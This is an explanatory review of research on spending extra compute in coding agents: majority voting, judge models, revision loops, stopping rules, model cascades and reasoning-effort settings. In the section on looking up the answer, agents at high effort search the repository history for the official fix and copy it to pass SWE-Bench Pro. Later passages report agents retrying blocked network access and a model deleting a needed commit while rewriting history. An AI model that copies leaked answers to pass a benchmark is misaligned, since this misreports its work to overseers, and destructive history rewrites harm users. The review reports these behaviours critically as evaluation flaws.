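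He and colleagues also kept the fuzzer's inputs but replaced the clustering with judges. When GPT-4.1 mini rated each candidate from 1 to 10, the score for programs by the weaker GPT-4.1 nano rose from 46.4% to 50.9%. The ratings made no difference for the two stronger models. In the one case where the judge helped, it was a better programmer than the model it judged, so some of the gain may come from its own ability to solve the problems. The ratings used 14.3 million tokens. Comparing candidates in pairs used about 100 million and did no better overall.

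### When the majority is wrong

Like any vote, DiffCodeGen goes wrong when the most common answer is a shared mistake. A fuzzer may find plenty of inputs that expose the disagreement, but the wrong programs will outvote the right ones on each of them. Better inputs help only if the programs agreed because earlier inputs missed a case where they differ. He et al. name shared misconceptions and ambiguous problem statements as the main dangers. Programs that use random numbers or the current time are also a problem, because two correct ones can give different outputs.

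Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B write ten inputs for each LiveCodeBench problem, added the inputs given in the problem statement, and compared many programs on them. Even among programs that agreed with the majority on every input, 44.2% of the smaller model's and 51.9% of the larger model's were wrong.

A single program from either model is wrong about 74% of the time. Full agreement multiplies the odds that a program is correct by roughly 3.6 for one model and 2.7 for the other, well short of the factor of ten in the earlier worked example. Disagreement is more informative, since programs that matched the majority on half the inputs or fewer failed the hidden tests more than 91% of the time. A system can therefore use agreement to discard bad candidates with some confidence, but it should not treat the program it chooses as verified.

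### Scoring models against generated tests

Scoring a program with a model that reads it is quicker than writing tests and running them. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed both methods on 467 contest problems with eight candidate programs each. Writing eight tests per problem took 979 seconds in total and running them took another 517, together 3.20 seconds per problem. The scoring model took 146 seconds, or 0.31 per problem. It chose about as well as the generated tests across four benchmarks.

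The reported tenfold reduction in latency leaves out the time needed to generate the candidates, which both methods share. If that takes 3 seconds per problem, the totals are 6.2 and 3.3 seconds, so the faster method takes a little over half as long. The longer the model reasons before writing each program, the less the choice of selector matters to the wait. The reported latencies are also averages over a batch on one processor, like those for DiffCodeGen.

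Zhu and colleagues report that the program with the highest score was correct 79.8% of the time. The programs came from a model being trained on the same problem collection that supplied the scoring model's training data, so this figure probably overstates how well the scores work on unfamiliar tasks. Xu and colleagues retested a different scoring model and gained 1.4 points from 32 candidates, which suggests that such models may not transfer.

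When a program fails a generated test, either the program or the test may be wrong, so each can also be used to check the other. *TEX* (Gokul, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) has four copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each write a test and a patch for the same bug, then runs every test on every patch. Each copy sees the results for its own test and patch and revises both. A test that every patch fails is probably too strict, and a patch that fails most of the tests probably doesn't fix the bug. Sharing the sixteen pass-or-fail results takes far less text than sharing four long histories of reasoning.

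After three rounds, the share of valid tests had risen from 77.4% to 84.4%, with nearly all of the gain in the first round. Considering only tests that failed on the unrepaired code, and picking the one that the most patches passed, raised the share to 86.4%. Bug repair was much harder to improve. The success rate of a randomly chosen patch rose from 57.8% to 59.8%, although at least one of the four original patches was correct for 68.4% of the bugs. Gokul and colleagues calculate that running four agents for three rounds takes twelve times as much computation as running a single agent. The figure is sixteen times if it includes the four initial attempts that supply the first feedback. They note that General AgentBench, a benchmark for general-purpose agents, also identifies the difficulty of recognising good attempts as a bottleneck.

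### Choosing among repairs to real projects

A contest program reads some input and prints some output, so a fuzzer can compare eighteen of them in a minute. A patch changes a few lines of a large project, and that code may need a database, a configuration file or a particular sequence of calls before it can run. Recent selectors for repository tasks therefore mostly read the candidate patches instead of running them.

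*SWE-World*, by Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), reports the largest gain. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to repair bugs and a second model of the same size to predict, without running any code, which tests a patch would pass. The second model scored each of eight attempts three times, and the system submitted the attempt with the highest average score. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55.0% to 68.2%.

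But the judging model's prompt contains the reference patch and the benchmark's hidden tests, which a user with an unsolved bug doesn't have. The model that simulated the output of the agent's commands also saw the reference patch, so the attempts themselves had help too. The 13.2-point gain therefore shows how well the judge can compare an attempt with a known answer, but is little evidence of how well it could choose without one. Two earlier selectors, which score an attempt from its history, reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same eight attempts, and their gains of 4 to 5 points are a better guide to what selection could do for a user here. In a separate test, the SWE-World judge was right about only 75% of the patches, even though it could see the answer.

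NVIDIA ran several copies of Nemotron 3.5 Super on a task in parallel, then used the same model, rather than a separate judge, to compare the attempts two at a time. The model graded both attempts on a 20-step scale for each of three criteria: whether the attempt followed the task description, whether the terminal output indicated that it succeeded, and whether any errors remained unresolved. Because models can favour whichever attempt they read first, each grading was repeated with the order reversed, making six gradings per pair.

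With five attempts, the model first compares neighbours around a ring, then compares the two leaders with each other and with the other three. This covers eight or nine of the ten possible pairs and takes about fifty gradings, each of which involves reading two full attempts.

With three attempts per task, this added 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 2.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 1.9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. With five attempts, the score rose from 62.7% to 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 24.6% to 34.5% on DeepSWE, a set of longer software tasks.

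Those larger gains still take more than four times as much computation per success on Terminal-Bench. Making one attempt per task takes an average of 1.6 attempts per success, while making five and selecting one takes 7.0, not counting the computation for grading. *SWE-Replay* (2026), which reuses parts of earlier attempts, lowers the cost of repeated sampling by up to 17.4%.

### Pruning before an attempt is finished

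All these systems run every attempt to the end and then discard most of them. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses at each step. Before work on an issue begins, a model lists criteria for the repair, such as which files it should touch and what kind of change it should make. At each step the agent proposes several next actions, such as opening a file or editing a function. A second model scores how promising the attempt would look with each action added, and the harness carries out only the best one or few.

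Han and colleagues give a simple account of the cost. Let c_p be the cost of proposing an action, c_g that of scoring it and c_e that of carrying it out. For N complete attempts of T steps each, ignoring the final selection, and for guided attempts with K proposals per step of which the harness carries out B, the costs are

complete attempts = N × T × (c_p + c_e)

guided attempts = T × (K × c_p + K × c_g + B × c_e)

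Suppose that N and K are both 8, B is 1, proposing and scoring each take 1 unit, and carrying out an action takes 4. Eight complete attempts then take 40 units per step, and the guided version takes 20. If carrying out an action takes only 1 unit, the totals are 16 and 17, so the guided version saves nothing. Pruning helps when running commands takes a lot of time or computation compared with reading and scoring proposals, as with a test suite that takes minutes.

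Waiting time depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. Eight complete attempts can run side by side, so in the first example each step takes 5 units of time (1 to propose and 4 to carry out). The guided version takes 6 units per step, even if it makes all the proposals at once, because it must score them before carrying one out. It saves time only if better choices lead to shorter attempts, or if the user lacks the hardware to run eight in parallel. With B = 1, it also produces only one final attempt, so there is no alternative if an early decision was bad. Han and colleagues report lower token use and latency for their full system, which also includes new training data and reinforcement learning.

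### Why the gains differ so much

Selection added 13.5 points in one of these experiments and 1.1 in another, partly because the starting scores differed. DiffCodeGen added 13.5 points for GPT-4o mini, 8.6 for GPT-4.1 mini and 2.7 for GPT-5 nano. But GPT-5 nano initially failed on only 11.5% of the problems, and the method removed between 23% and 24% of the failures for all three models. It removed under 6% for Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, which started close to GPT-4o mini, so starting scores don't explain all of the difference.

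Low coverage also limits how much a selector can help. When Xu and colleagues drew 256 programs per problem from Qwen3-4B, coverage was only 40.1%, up from 26.0% for one program. More varied solutions should help in principle, but varying the prompt is not a substitute. In repeated runs of DiffCodeGen, rewording the prompt 18 times gave scores 0.9 to 1.6 points lower than sampling 18 times from the original prompt.

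The number of attempts alone cannot explain NVIDIA's results. Its two large gains on coding tasks came with five attempts and its three small gains with three, but on BrowseComp, a test of web research, three attempts gave a gain of 8.3 points, about 70% of the gap between a single attempt and coverage. One plausible reason for the difference is how much evidence an attempt leaves of whether it worked. On Terminal-Bench, the output often shows whether a server started or a program compiled. On SWE-bench, a patch that looks complete and passes every visible test can still fail a hidden test for a case that the issue barely mentions.

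The SWE-World experiment isolates the effect of the verifier, because three selectors chose from the same eight attempts per task. The results ranged from 59.4% to 68.2%, and the selector with the highest score had access to the answer.

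## Experiments that run the code and revise it

A revision loop can sometimes produce a correct program when every program a selector could choose from is wrong. Most coding agents rely on such loops. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examines nine agents and finds that six, including OpenHands and Codex CLI, revise a single attempt without comparing independent ones.

Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026), in *Selective Left-Shift*, write the loop out as an algorithm, which they use to produce training examples:

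1. The model writes a program from the task description.
2. The harness runs the program on a set of tests in an isolated environment.
3. If every test passes, the harness returns the program and stops.
4. Otherwise it collects feedback, either an error message or one failed test with the expected and actual output.
5. The model receives the task, its last program and the feedback, and writes a new version. The harness goes back to step 2 unless it has reached the maximum number of rounds.

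Each revision produces a new program, c_(k+1) = M(p, c_k, e_k), where M is the model, p the task, c_k the current program and e_k the feedback on it. The model's input here leaves out earlier programs, whereas an agent working in a repository usually keeps the history of all its steps.

### What the feedback adds

A bare pass or fail result shows the model only whether something is wrong. A compiler or runtime error usually gives the line and the kind of mistake. A failed test reported with its input, expected output and actual output gives a concrete example of the failure, but not its cause. A debugger adds the values of variables as the program runs. A written explanation can identify the cause if the person or model that wrote it diagnosed the bug correctly.

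In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four chances to repair each failed program. The models fixed about 77% of name errors, where a program refers to something undefined, but only about 45% of assertion errors, where it runs and gives the wrong result.

An example from Samaraweera and colleagues shows how little can be learned from a count of failed tests. A model wrote a Julia function to add up the digits of a number, and the harness reported that all four tests failed. The paper attributes the failures to negative numbers and modular arithmetic. But the printed program handles 123, 0 and 1000 correctly, so it should fail only one of the four tests shown with the corrected version, the one that uses −456. A more likely cause is that the function was named `sum_digits`, while those tests call `sum_of_digits`. The model's second version changed both the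 name and the arithmetic, so it passed.

A wrong test can do more damage in a loop than in a selector. Suppose the model repairs both classes in the username bug, but has also written a test that expects the site to remove the line break and accept the name. The correct patch fails this test, so the model revises the patch until the site removes the line break, and the loop stops with a wrong program. A selector using the same test would also choose badly, but the correct patch would still be among the candidates. Wrong tests are common. In the TEX experiment described earlier, more than a fifth of the tests the model wrote were invalid before revision.

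### Repair compared with fresh programs

A loop that runs code and revises it nearly always beats generating a single program, simply because it gets more attempts. To find out whether the feedback helps, experimenters have to compare the loop with the same number of independently generated programs.

Repair wins if the model fixes a failed program more often than a fresh program would solve the same task. That is easier than it sounds, because failures come mostly from hard tasks. In the earlier example, half the tasks had p = 0.58 and half had p = 0.02, so a first program succeeded 30% of the time. After one failure, a fresh program succeeds with probability

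(0.42 × 0.58 + 0.98 × 0.02) / (0.42 + 0.98) = 0.19

so repair only has to work more than 19% of the time.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing failed programs with generating more independent ones, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of interview and contest questions, the model wrote several initial programs, then produced an explanation and a repair for each one that failed. Initial programs and repairs both counted towards the budget. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each once, it solved 5% more problems than with 20 independent programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, it solved 3% fewer than with 22 independent ones. Starting with a varied set of programs mattered more than repairing any one of them repeatedly. It also keeps the wait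 short, because the model can write all ten programs in parallel and then do the same with the repairs.

The main weakness was the model's explanation of why its code failed. Olausson and colleagues asked 16 programmers to explain the bugs in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 33.3% of the time when it used its own explanations and 52.6% when it used the programmers' explanations. On contest-level problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers.

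Olausson and colleagues let the loop use the complete test suite, so it stopped only on correct programs. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) used a more realistic setup. The model got feedback from public tests, and the system used the same tests to choose one program. The researchers then used private tests to check whether that program was correct. The table gives the percentage of contest problems solved with a budget of three programs.

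| Model | Independent programs | Independent, with reasoning prompts | Revision | Revision, with reasoning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.3 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.9 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 40.1 |

Without prompts to reason through the problem, revision made GPT-4o 4.5 points worse and the two Llama models slightly better. With those prompts, revision improved all three. But the budget counts programs but not reasoning tokens, so the results in the last column may have required considerably more computation than those in the first.

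Llama 3.1 70B did best with no more than three turns per chain when it had a budget of 100 programs and ten submissions. Simple feedback worked best for most models. More detailed feedback made successive programs more alike, which helps to fix a small mistake but not a wrong approach.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the effect of feedback from the effect of seeing the failed program. Three small Qwen models got up to eight retries at each of 378 short Python tasks. In one condition, the model received only the original task again. In the others, it also saw its failed program, with either only a notice that the program was wrong, the test output, or the test output and an instruction to diagnose the failure first. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

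| Model size | Original task only | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Test output added no detectable benefit over the bare notice. Seeing the failed program made the two smaller models do worse, which Verma attributes to anchoring. When the model could see its previous program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when it could not. The harm shrank as the models' first programs improved. If Verma had compared the loop with test output only with a single program, the loop would have appeared to gain 12.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters.

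Training can reduce anchoring. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on its own successful revision chains, after which its revisions became more varied. The original model, in a run at a higher temperature, had scored 24.1% whether it wrote independent programs or revised its code. The fine-tuned model scored 26.2% with independent programs and 29.7% with revision. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes similar training, in which a model learns to revise patches over at most five rounds, using the results of one hidden test.

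#### Reasoning models

Most of these experiments used models that do not reason at length unless prompted. Arimbur tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length by default. It gained the most on HumanEval, rising from 73.2% to 90.2% over four rounds of repair. Part of that gain came from fixing formatting, because the model sometimes mixed its reasoning into the code of its first program. The feedback also came from the same tests that decided the score. From a separate comparison of token use, Arimbur concludes that repairing a program becomes more worthwhile, relative to writing a new one, as models get more capable. That fits the shrinking penalty in Verma's results.

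*PHITSBench* (2026) tests systems on writing input files for a radiation simulator. Codex CLI, with the xhigh effort setting and no limit on revisions, solved 63 of 86 problems. A custom system limited to five repair rounds solved 57. Feedback from running the simulator added 9 to 16 percentage points over the best system that wrote each file in one pass. However, that system had only one try at each problem, so it is still unclear whether a reasoning model does better by revising than by starting afresh with the same amount of computation.

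### Longer loops on repository tasks

An agent working in a repository needs many steps just to find the relevant code, so a step limit can end an attempt before the agent has a patch to revise. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model for this kind of work and raised its limit from 25 to 150 steps on SWE-bench Verified. The success rate rose to 61.4% and flattened beyond 125 steps.

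When the limit was 150 steps, attempts averaged 111 steps, and many took between 120 and 140. A limit of 25 or 50 would have cut most of these short. Much of the improvement probably came from letting attempts finish, so the curve is weak evidence that more checking improves a finished patch.

The number of steps also predicts quality poorly. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged about 94 steps and solved 57.8% of the tasks. Song and colleagues later gave the trained model tools for jumping to a function's definition or its callers, and trained it further. It then averaged 92 steps and solved 61.0% of the tasks, almost the same share as when it averaged 111 steps.

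If the model receives the whole history at every step, each step uses more input tokens than the last. When every step adds h tokens to the history, K steps require about h × K² / 2 input tokens in total, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input. In SWE-Master, an average attempt used 5.5 million input tokens to produce 32,500 output tokens.

*PhoenixRepair* (2026) combines revision with trying different locations in the code. With the model Qwen3-Coder-Plus, success fell by 3.4% of its original value without revision and by 2.9% when the system tried only one location.

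### Making an agent continue

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested the effect of making agents work longer. Their benchmark, General AgentBench, mixes 130 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench with tasks in search, reasoning and tool use. Whenever an agent tried to finish before its history had reached a set length, the harness prompted it to continue. The researchers ran each task from scratch at several lengths. As the set length increased, accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, though for some models it fell from the start.

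Li and colleagues suggest two causes. Agents lost correct answers they had already found, because the growing history interfered with their earlier reasoning. Each run also started from scratch, so an agent could by chance take an unsuccessful route at a higher budget. Chance can explain why single tasks flip between solved and unsolved, but not why the average falls. Losing correct answers can explain the fall, and the experiment makes such losses more likely because agents must keep working even after they have a correct patch. The agents in SWE-Master could submit whenever they chose, which may be why their curve flattened instead of falling.

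The experimenters tried two remedies. In one, the agent summarised its progress before each turn. In the other, GPT-5 checked the work and the agent revised it. GPT-5's feedback raised scores, especially on coding, but accuracy still levelled off or fell as runs got longer.

To locate the plateau, they take the average change in accuracy d between two neighbouring budgets and compute a lower confidence bound:

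C = d − z × s × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

Here s is the standard error of d, z sets the confidence level, and n is the number of tasks sampled from a benchmark of N. The plateau is the budget beyond which C is zero or less for every further increase. For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, the plateau was 112,000 tokens.

This definition can place the plateau too early when there are few tasks. If one in five of the 130 coding tasks changes its result between two budgets, an average gain below about 6 points counts as no gain at 95% confidence. A plateau on coding therefore means that any further improvement was too small for the experiment to detect.

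When the agents made independent attempts instead, going from one attempt to four raised coverage by about half on average, but the agents often failed to pick out the correct attempt and sometimes chose less accurately as the number of attempts grew. GPT-5 was generally a worse judge of the models' work than the models themselves. Li and colleagues suspect that a model finds its own way of solving a problem easier to assess. But they scored these judgements only on correct attempts, so a judge that accepted almost everything would also have scored well.

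### Searches guided by a score

Some programming problems, such as shortening a delivery route or speeding up a calculation, have better and worse solutions rather than a single correct one, and a program can measure how good each solution is. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses such measurements to run a much longer loop. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. The system draws earlier programs from a database, prompts language models to modify them, scores the results and adds the best correct ones to the database. It also keeps some variety among them so that the search does not settle on one approach too soon.

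A numerical score makes long runs useful. The search can build on a program that is 1% faster, whereas a pass-or-fail test treats all failures alike. The database keeps the best program found, so a bad revision cannot destroy it the way revisions destroyed correct answers in General AgentBench. The final program is also easy to choose, because the score that guided the search ranks the results.

Running more evaluations still brings diminishing returns. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports results for OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, on a prediction task where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On held-out data, OpenEvolve reached 0.850 by the tenth evaluation and peaked at 0.862 by about the thousandth, so roughly 990 further evaluations added 0.012. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) describes a newer system that also evolves the guidance it gives to its coding agents.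 One run has 15 iterations of 40 to 60 minutes each, so it takes 10 to 15 hours and uses 20 to 30 GPU-hours.

Useful changes can be small and come late in a search. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) describes one search in which the model, at iteration 99, added a check for a failure that the program had been ignoring. In another search, at iteration 46, the model replaced a full sort with a faster partial one, and the score improved by about 9.2 × 10^18. That is close to the largest number a 64-bit integer can hold, so the earlier program had probably received a placeholder score for an invalid result.

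A long search is also more likely to find a program that scores well by luck. Suppose 50 programs are equally good, and random variation in a single run has a standard deviation of 5%. The one with the highest score will look about 11% better than it really is. Averaging 600 independent runs of each program reduces this error to about 0.5%. The instructions in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) require each of 50 evaluations to run the program 600 times, on 60 problem instances with ten repetitions each, using fixed random seeds and a fixed time limit. The agent may not change a program during its evaluation or present a repeated run as a new algorithm. Even with precise averages, the search can favor programs that suit only those 60 instances, so a final check needs new ones.

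### Deciding when to stop

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) describes one tool that allows three rounds and another that allows ten. Small limits seem sensible for short functions. Verma found that about half the attainable gain came within two retries, and in Arimbur's experiments two repair rounds gave 76% to 95% of the attainable gain.

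A repository agent may need a hundred steps, and it can also fail to stop when it should. Early in SWE-Master's reinforcement learning, about 20% of attempts ran out of budget without submitting anything. Song and colleagues tested the code these attempts left and found that 24.3% of the attempts had already fixed the issue. Some agents had kept checking a finished repair, and others had written tests so strict that their own correct patches failed. After each step, the harness now reports how many remain, and it submits whatever code exists when the budget runs out.

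A harness can also stop one model and hand the task to a stronger one. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, simulated this with GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) and GLM-4.7 (355 billion), using recorded runs on 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The small model tries each task first. If it fails or exceeds a time limit, the large model starts the task from the beginning.

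| Policy | Tasks solved | GPU-hours in total | Average minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 71.2% | 2,585 | 41.6 |
| Small model first, up to 120 minutes | 73.4% | 2,160 | 84.5 |

The cascade used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours but took twice as long. The large model's figures imply that it occupied about eight GPUs at a time, so replacing some of its minutes with a larger number of minutes on the small model, which used fewer GPUs, reduced the total GPU-hours. With a 30-minute limit on the small model, the average time was 65.5 minutes.

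Zhou and colleagues argue that running time is a useful sign of difficulty, because the small model tends to finish the tasks it can solve. But the largest saving came with a limit of 120 minutes, already the maximum for any run. At that setting the time limit had little effect, and the decision to hand over depended mainly on whether the patch passed the benchmark's own tests. With the weaker checks available to a user, the harness would accept some of the small model's wrong patches, and the success rate could fall below 73.4%.

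The cascade also saves too little to justify the delay when someone is waiting. It saves about 0.9 GPU-hours per task but takes 43 minutes longer, which costs about $24 at the hourly wage of $33.54 used earlier. The saving would cover that only if a GPU-hour cost more than about $26. Zhou and colleagues recommend the cascade for tasks that run in the background.

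## Comparisons of low and high reasoning effort

Few users build their own selector or revision loop, but almost anyone can change a reasoning effort setting. Sun and colleagues call this setting the main control users now have over their spending on inference. Users choose it before the work starts, usually by intuition, and it applies to every step of the attempt.

### How developers train the settings

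The settings have similar names across models, but developers produce them in different ways. Sun and colleagues list several. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in its instructions. Qwen3 has a token budget, and the software running it interrupts the reasoning when the budget runs out. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with a token budget for each problem, covering both reasoning and the text of tool calls, and penalised attempts that exceeded it. DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties and then trained V4 to imitate them. Thinking Machines Lab gave its model Inkling a numerical effort value during reinforcement learning and penalised it for every token.

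A simplified version of that last method uses the reward

reward = success − λ × tokens

where success is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, and λ is a price per token that is lower at higher effort. If λ is 0.00001, another 10,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. If λ is a tenth of that, 1 point is enough. The model therefore learns to reason longer and take more steps at the higher setting.

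But a higher setting can do better on average and still do worse on a particular bug, because training raises the average reward over many tasks and this formula doesn't compare the two settings on the same task. A longer attempt also has more chances to overwrite a correct patch or run out of time.

### Gains, losses and chance

Sun and colleagues gave eight models the same tasks at several settings. Two of their four benchmarks ask for a single answer: AIME 2026, with 30 competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond, with 198 graduate-level science questions. The other two, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a sample of 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, test coding. To limit the expense, the researchers gave each model only one attempt at each coding task per setting. Most of them work at Together AI, which sells access to open models, and they ran the study's open models mainly on its service.

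Higher effort improved mathematics scores in almost every case. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, rose from 72.3% at low effort to 97.3% at xhigh. The results on Terminal-Bench were less consistent. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with the last column giving results at xhigh for the first four models and at max for the others.

| Model | Reasoning off | Low | Medium | High | Highest tested |
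|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 | 75.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4 | – | – | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| Inkling | 42.7 | 31.5 | 29.2 | 36.0 | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5 | – | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2 | 56.2 | – | 64.0 | 69.7 |

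Luna, the smallest of the three OpenAI models, scored 21 points higher at xhigh than at low. Kimi K3 did worse at max than at low, and three models did better with reasoning switched off than at low. Each score comes from one attempt at each of 89 tasks, so its margin of error is roughly 8 to 10 points either way, and most differences between neighbouring settings could be noise.

Every model also failed some tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. When Sol went from high to xhigh, it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. This difference could easily be due to chance, because a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time if the two settings were equally good. A task that a model solves with probability 0.8 at both settings will be solved only at the lower setting in 16% of comparisons and only at the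 higher setting in another 16%.

To check this, Sun and colleagues analysed published results for five of the models on DeepSWE, where each model had made four attempts per setting at 113 long tasks. They counted a task as lost only if all four attempts at the higher setting failed. Losses still occurred between every pair of neighbouring settings. Between high and xhigh, for example, Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12. But such reversals were about as frequent as would be expected by chance, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that higher effort made any particular task harder. A user with one attempt still has no guarantee that a higher setting will solve a task that a lower one would have solved.

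*From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the noise by testing OpenAI's Sol in three harnesses. The agents worked on 83 bugs, each introduced into a Python project by a known change. One task was to repair the bug from a description of its symptoms, and another was to write a test that would fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one. Each percentage below comes from 249 attempts.

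| Effort | Bugs repaired | Cost per repair attempt | Valid tests written | Cost per test attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 59.0% | $0.26 | 63.5% | $0.19 |
| Medium | 65.9% | $0.37 | 64.3% | $0.24 |
| High | 67.1% | $0.92 | 70.3% | $0.46 |

Raising reasoning effort from low to medium produced 17 more repairs, at an extra cost of about $1.70 each. Going from medium to high produced only three more, at about $45 each. The step from medium to high was much better value for writing tests, where it produced 15 more successes at about $3.60 each. In a third task, identifying the faulty lines in a code change, the agents' average accuracy fell slightly, from 33.7% at low effort to 31.9% at high.

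The best effort setting for repairs also depended on the harness. Success peaked at medium effort in Codex and Claude Code but kept rising up to high effort in Mini-SWE-Agent, a much simpler harness. Shi and colleagues made only one attempt per combination, so these peaks may shift on a second run.

### Looking up the answer

Much of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro, where higher effort appeared to help most, came from agents finding the official fix. The benchmark's standard environment includes the project's full version history, which can contain the later change that fixed the bug. Sol read that change on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

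Sun and colleagues describe one such attempt. With reasoning off, the agent fixed a validation bug from the issue text and the code in 15 steps, for $0.19. At xhigh effort, it did the same work, then searched the history, found the official fix and replaced its own file with the official one. It then ran the official fix's tests and confirmed that the two files matched byte for byte. This took 27 steps and cost $1.00. Both attempts counted as equally successful on the benchmark.

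They then removed the history and blocked network access except to approved sources of software packages. The table compares the percentage of tasks solved in the two environments. GLM-5.2 has no low setting, so its "lowest" setting is high.

| Model | Original, lowest | Original, highest | Corrected, lowest | Corrected, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6 | 84.1 | 47.7 | 56.8 |
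| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.8 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4 | 77.3 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 56.8 | 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9 | 70.5 | 54.5 | 43.2 |
| Inkling | 18.2 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9 | 93.2 | 54.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1 | 84.1 | 54.5 | 72.7 |

From the lowest to the highest setting, the eight models gained an average of 26 points in the original environment and 8 points in the corrected one, where Sol's gain disappeared. At their highest setting, all eight models scored lower without the history than with it, and the drop was statistically significant for five.

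The corrected figures may slightly understate performance at high effort. The benchmark counts an attempt as a failure if it costs more than $5, which is more likely at high settings, and blocking web access also keeps the agent from reading ordinary documentation. Sol also kept looking for answers online on 68.2% of the corrected tasks at xhigh, compared with 9.1% at low. The network rules rejected every request, so these searches made attempts slower and more expensive without helping.

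### What agents do with the extra effort

To compare costs fairly, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model had solved at every setting, where extra effort could not have improved the result. On such tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro environment, Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh, a factor of 4.54. The average number of steps rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Input charges alone rose from $0.17 to $0.60 because the model had a longer history to reread. In the corrected environment, the highest setting cost between 1.8 and 25.6 times as much as the lowest, depending on the model.

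Higher effort also lengthens the wait. Adding the user's time at the hourly wage given earlier raises Sol's xhigh cost on the original tasks from $1.24 to $4.62. The difference corresponds to about six minutes of decoding per task.

Turning reasoning off does not reliably reduce cost. On tasks that Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 steps with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the total cost was 4.58 times as high with reasoning off. Turning reasoning off saved the reasoning tokens, but Luna spent far more on reprocessing its own history.

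A large share of the additional work at high effort is checking. Sun and colleagues had a model label what agents did in a sample of attempts. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro tasks, all eight models checked their work more at the highest setting. This was true of tasks they solved at both settings and of tasks they failed at both, so the additional checks often didn't change the result. On one Terminal-Bench task, which was to remove secrets from a code repository, GLM-5.2 passed at its lower setting. At max effort it checked more but failed, because it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit that the hidden test required.

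Weinberger and Hozez produced similar behaviour by changing only the user's prompt. Both work at PointFive, which sells software for reducing cloud and AI costs and so has a commercial interest in evidence of waste, but they fixed their hypotheses and thresholds before seeing the results. In their main experiment, six open models and Claude Sonnet 5 worked on 24 small coding tasks, each with hidden tests, under up to 18 versions of the instructions.

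When asked to consider several approaches before choosing one, the six open models produced 2.4 to 7.4 times as much reasoning. The agents typically considered three more approaches, discarded them all and implemented one. The success rate was 95.2% with this instruction and 96.5% without it. Asking the model to think very deeply roughly doubled the reasoning text, but a judge that did not know which prompt each agent had received found no more hypotheses and hardly any more evidence in it. Repeating the task description at length made almost no difference, so the extra reasoning came from what the prompts asked for, not their length.

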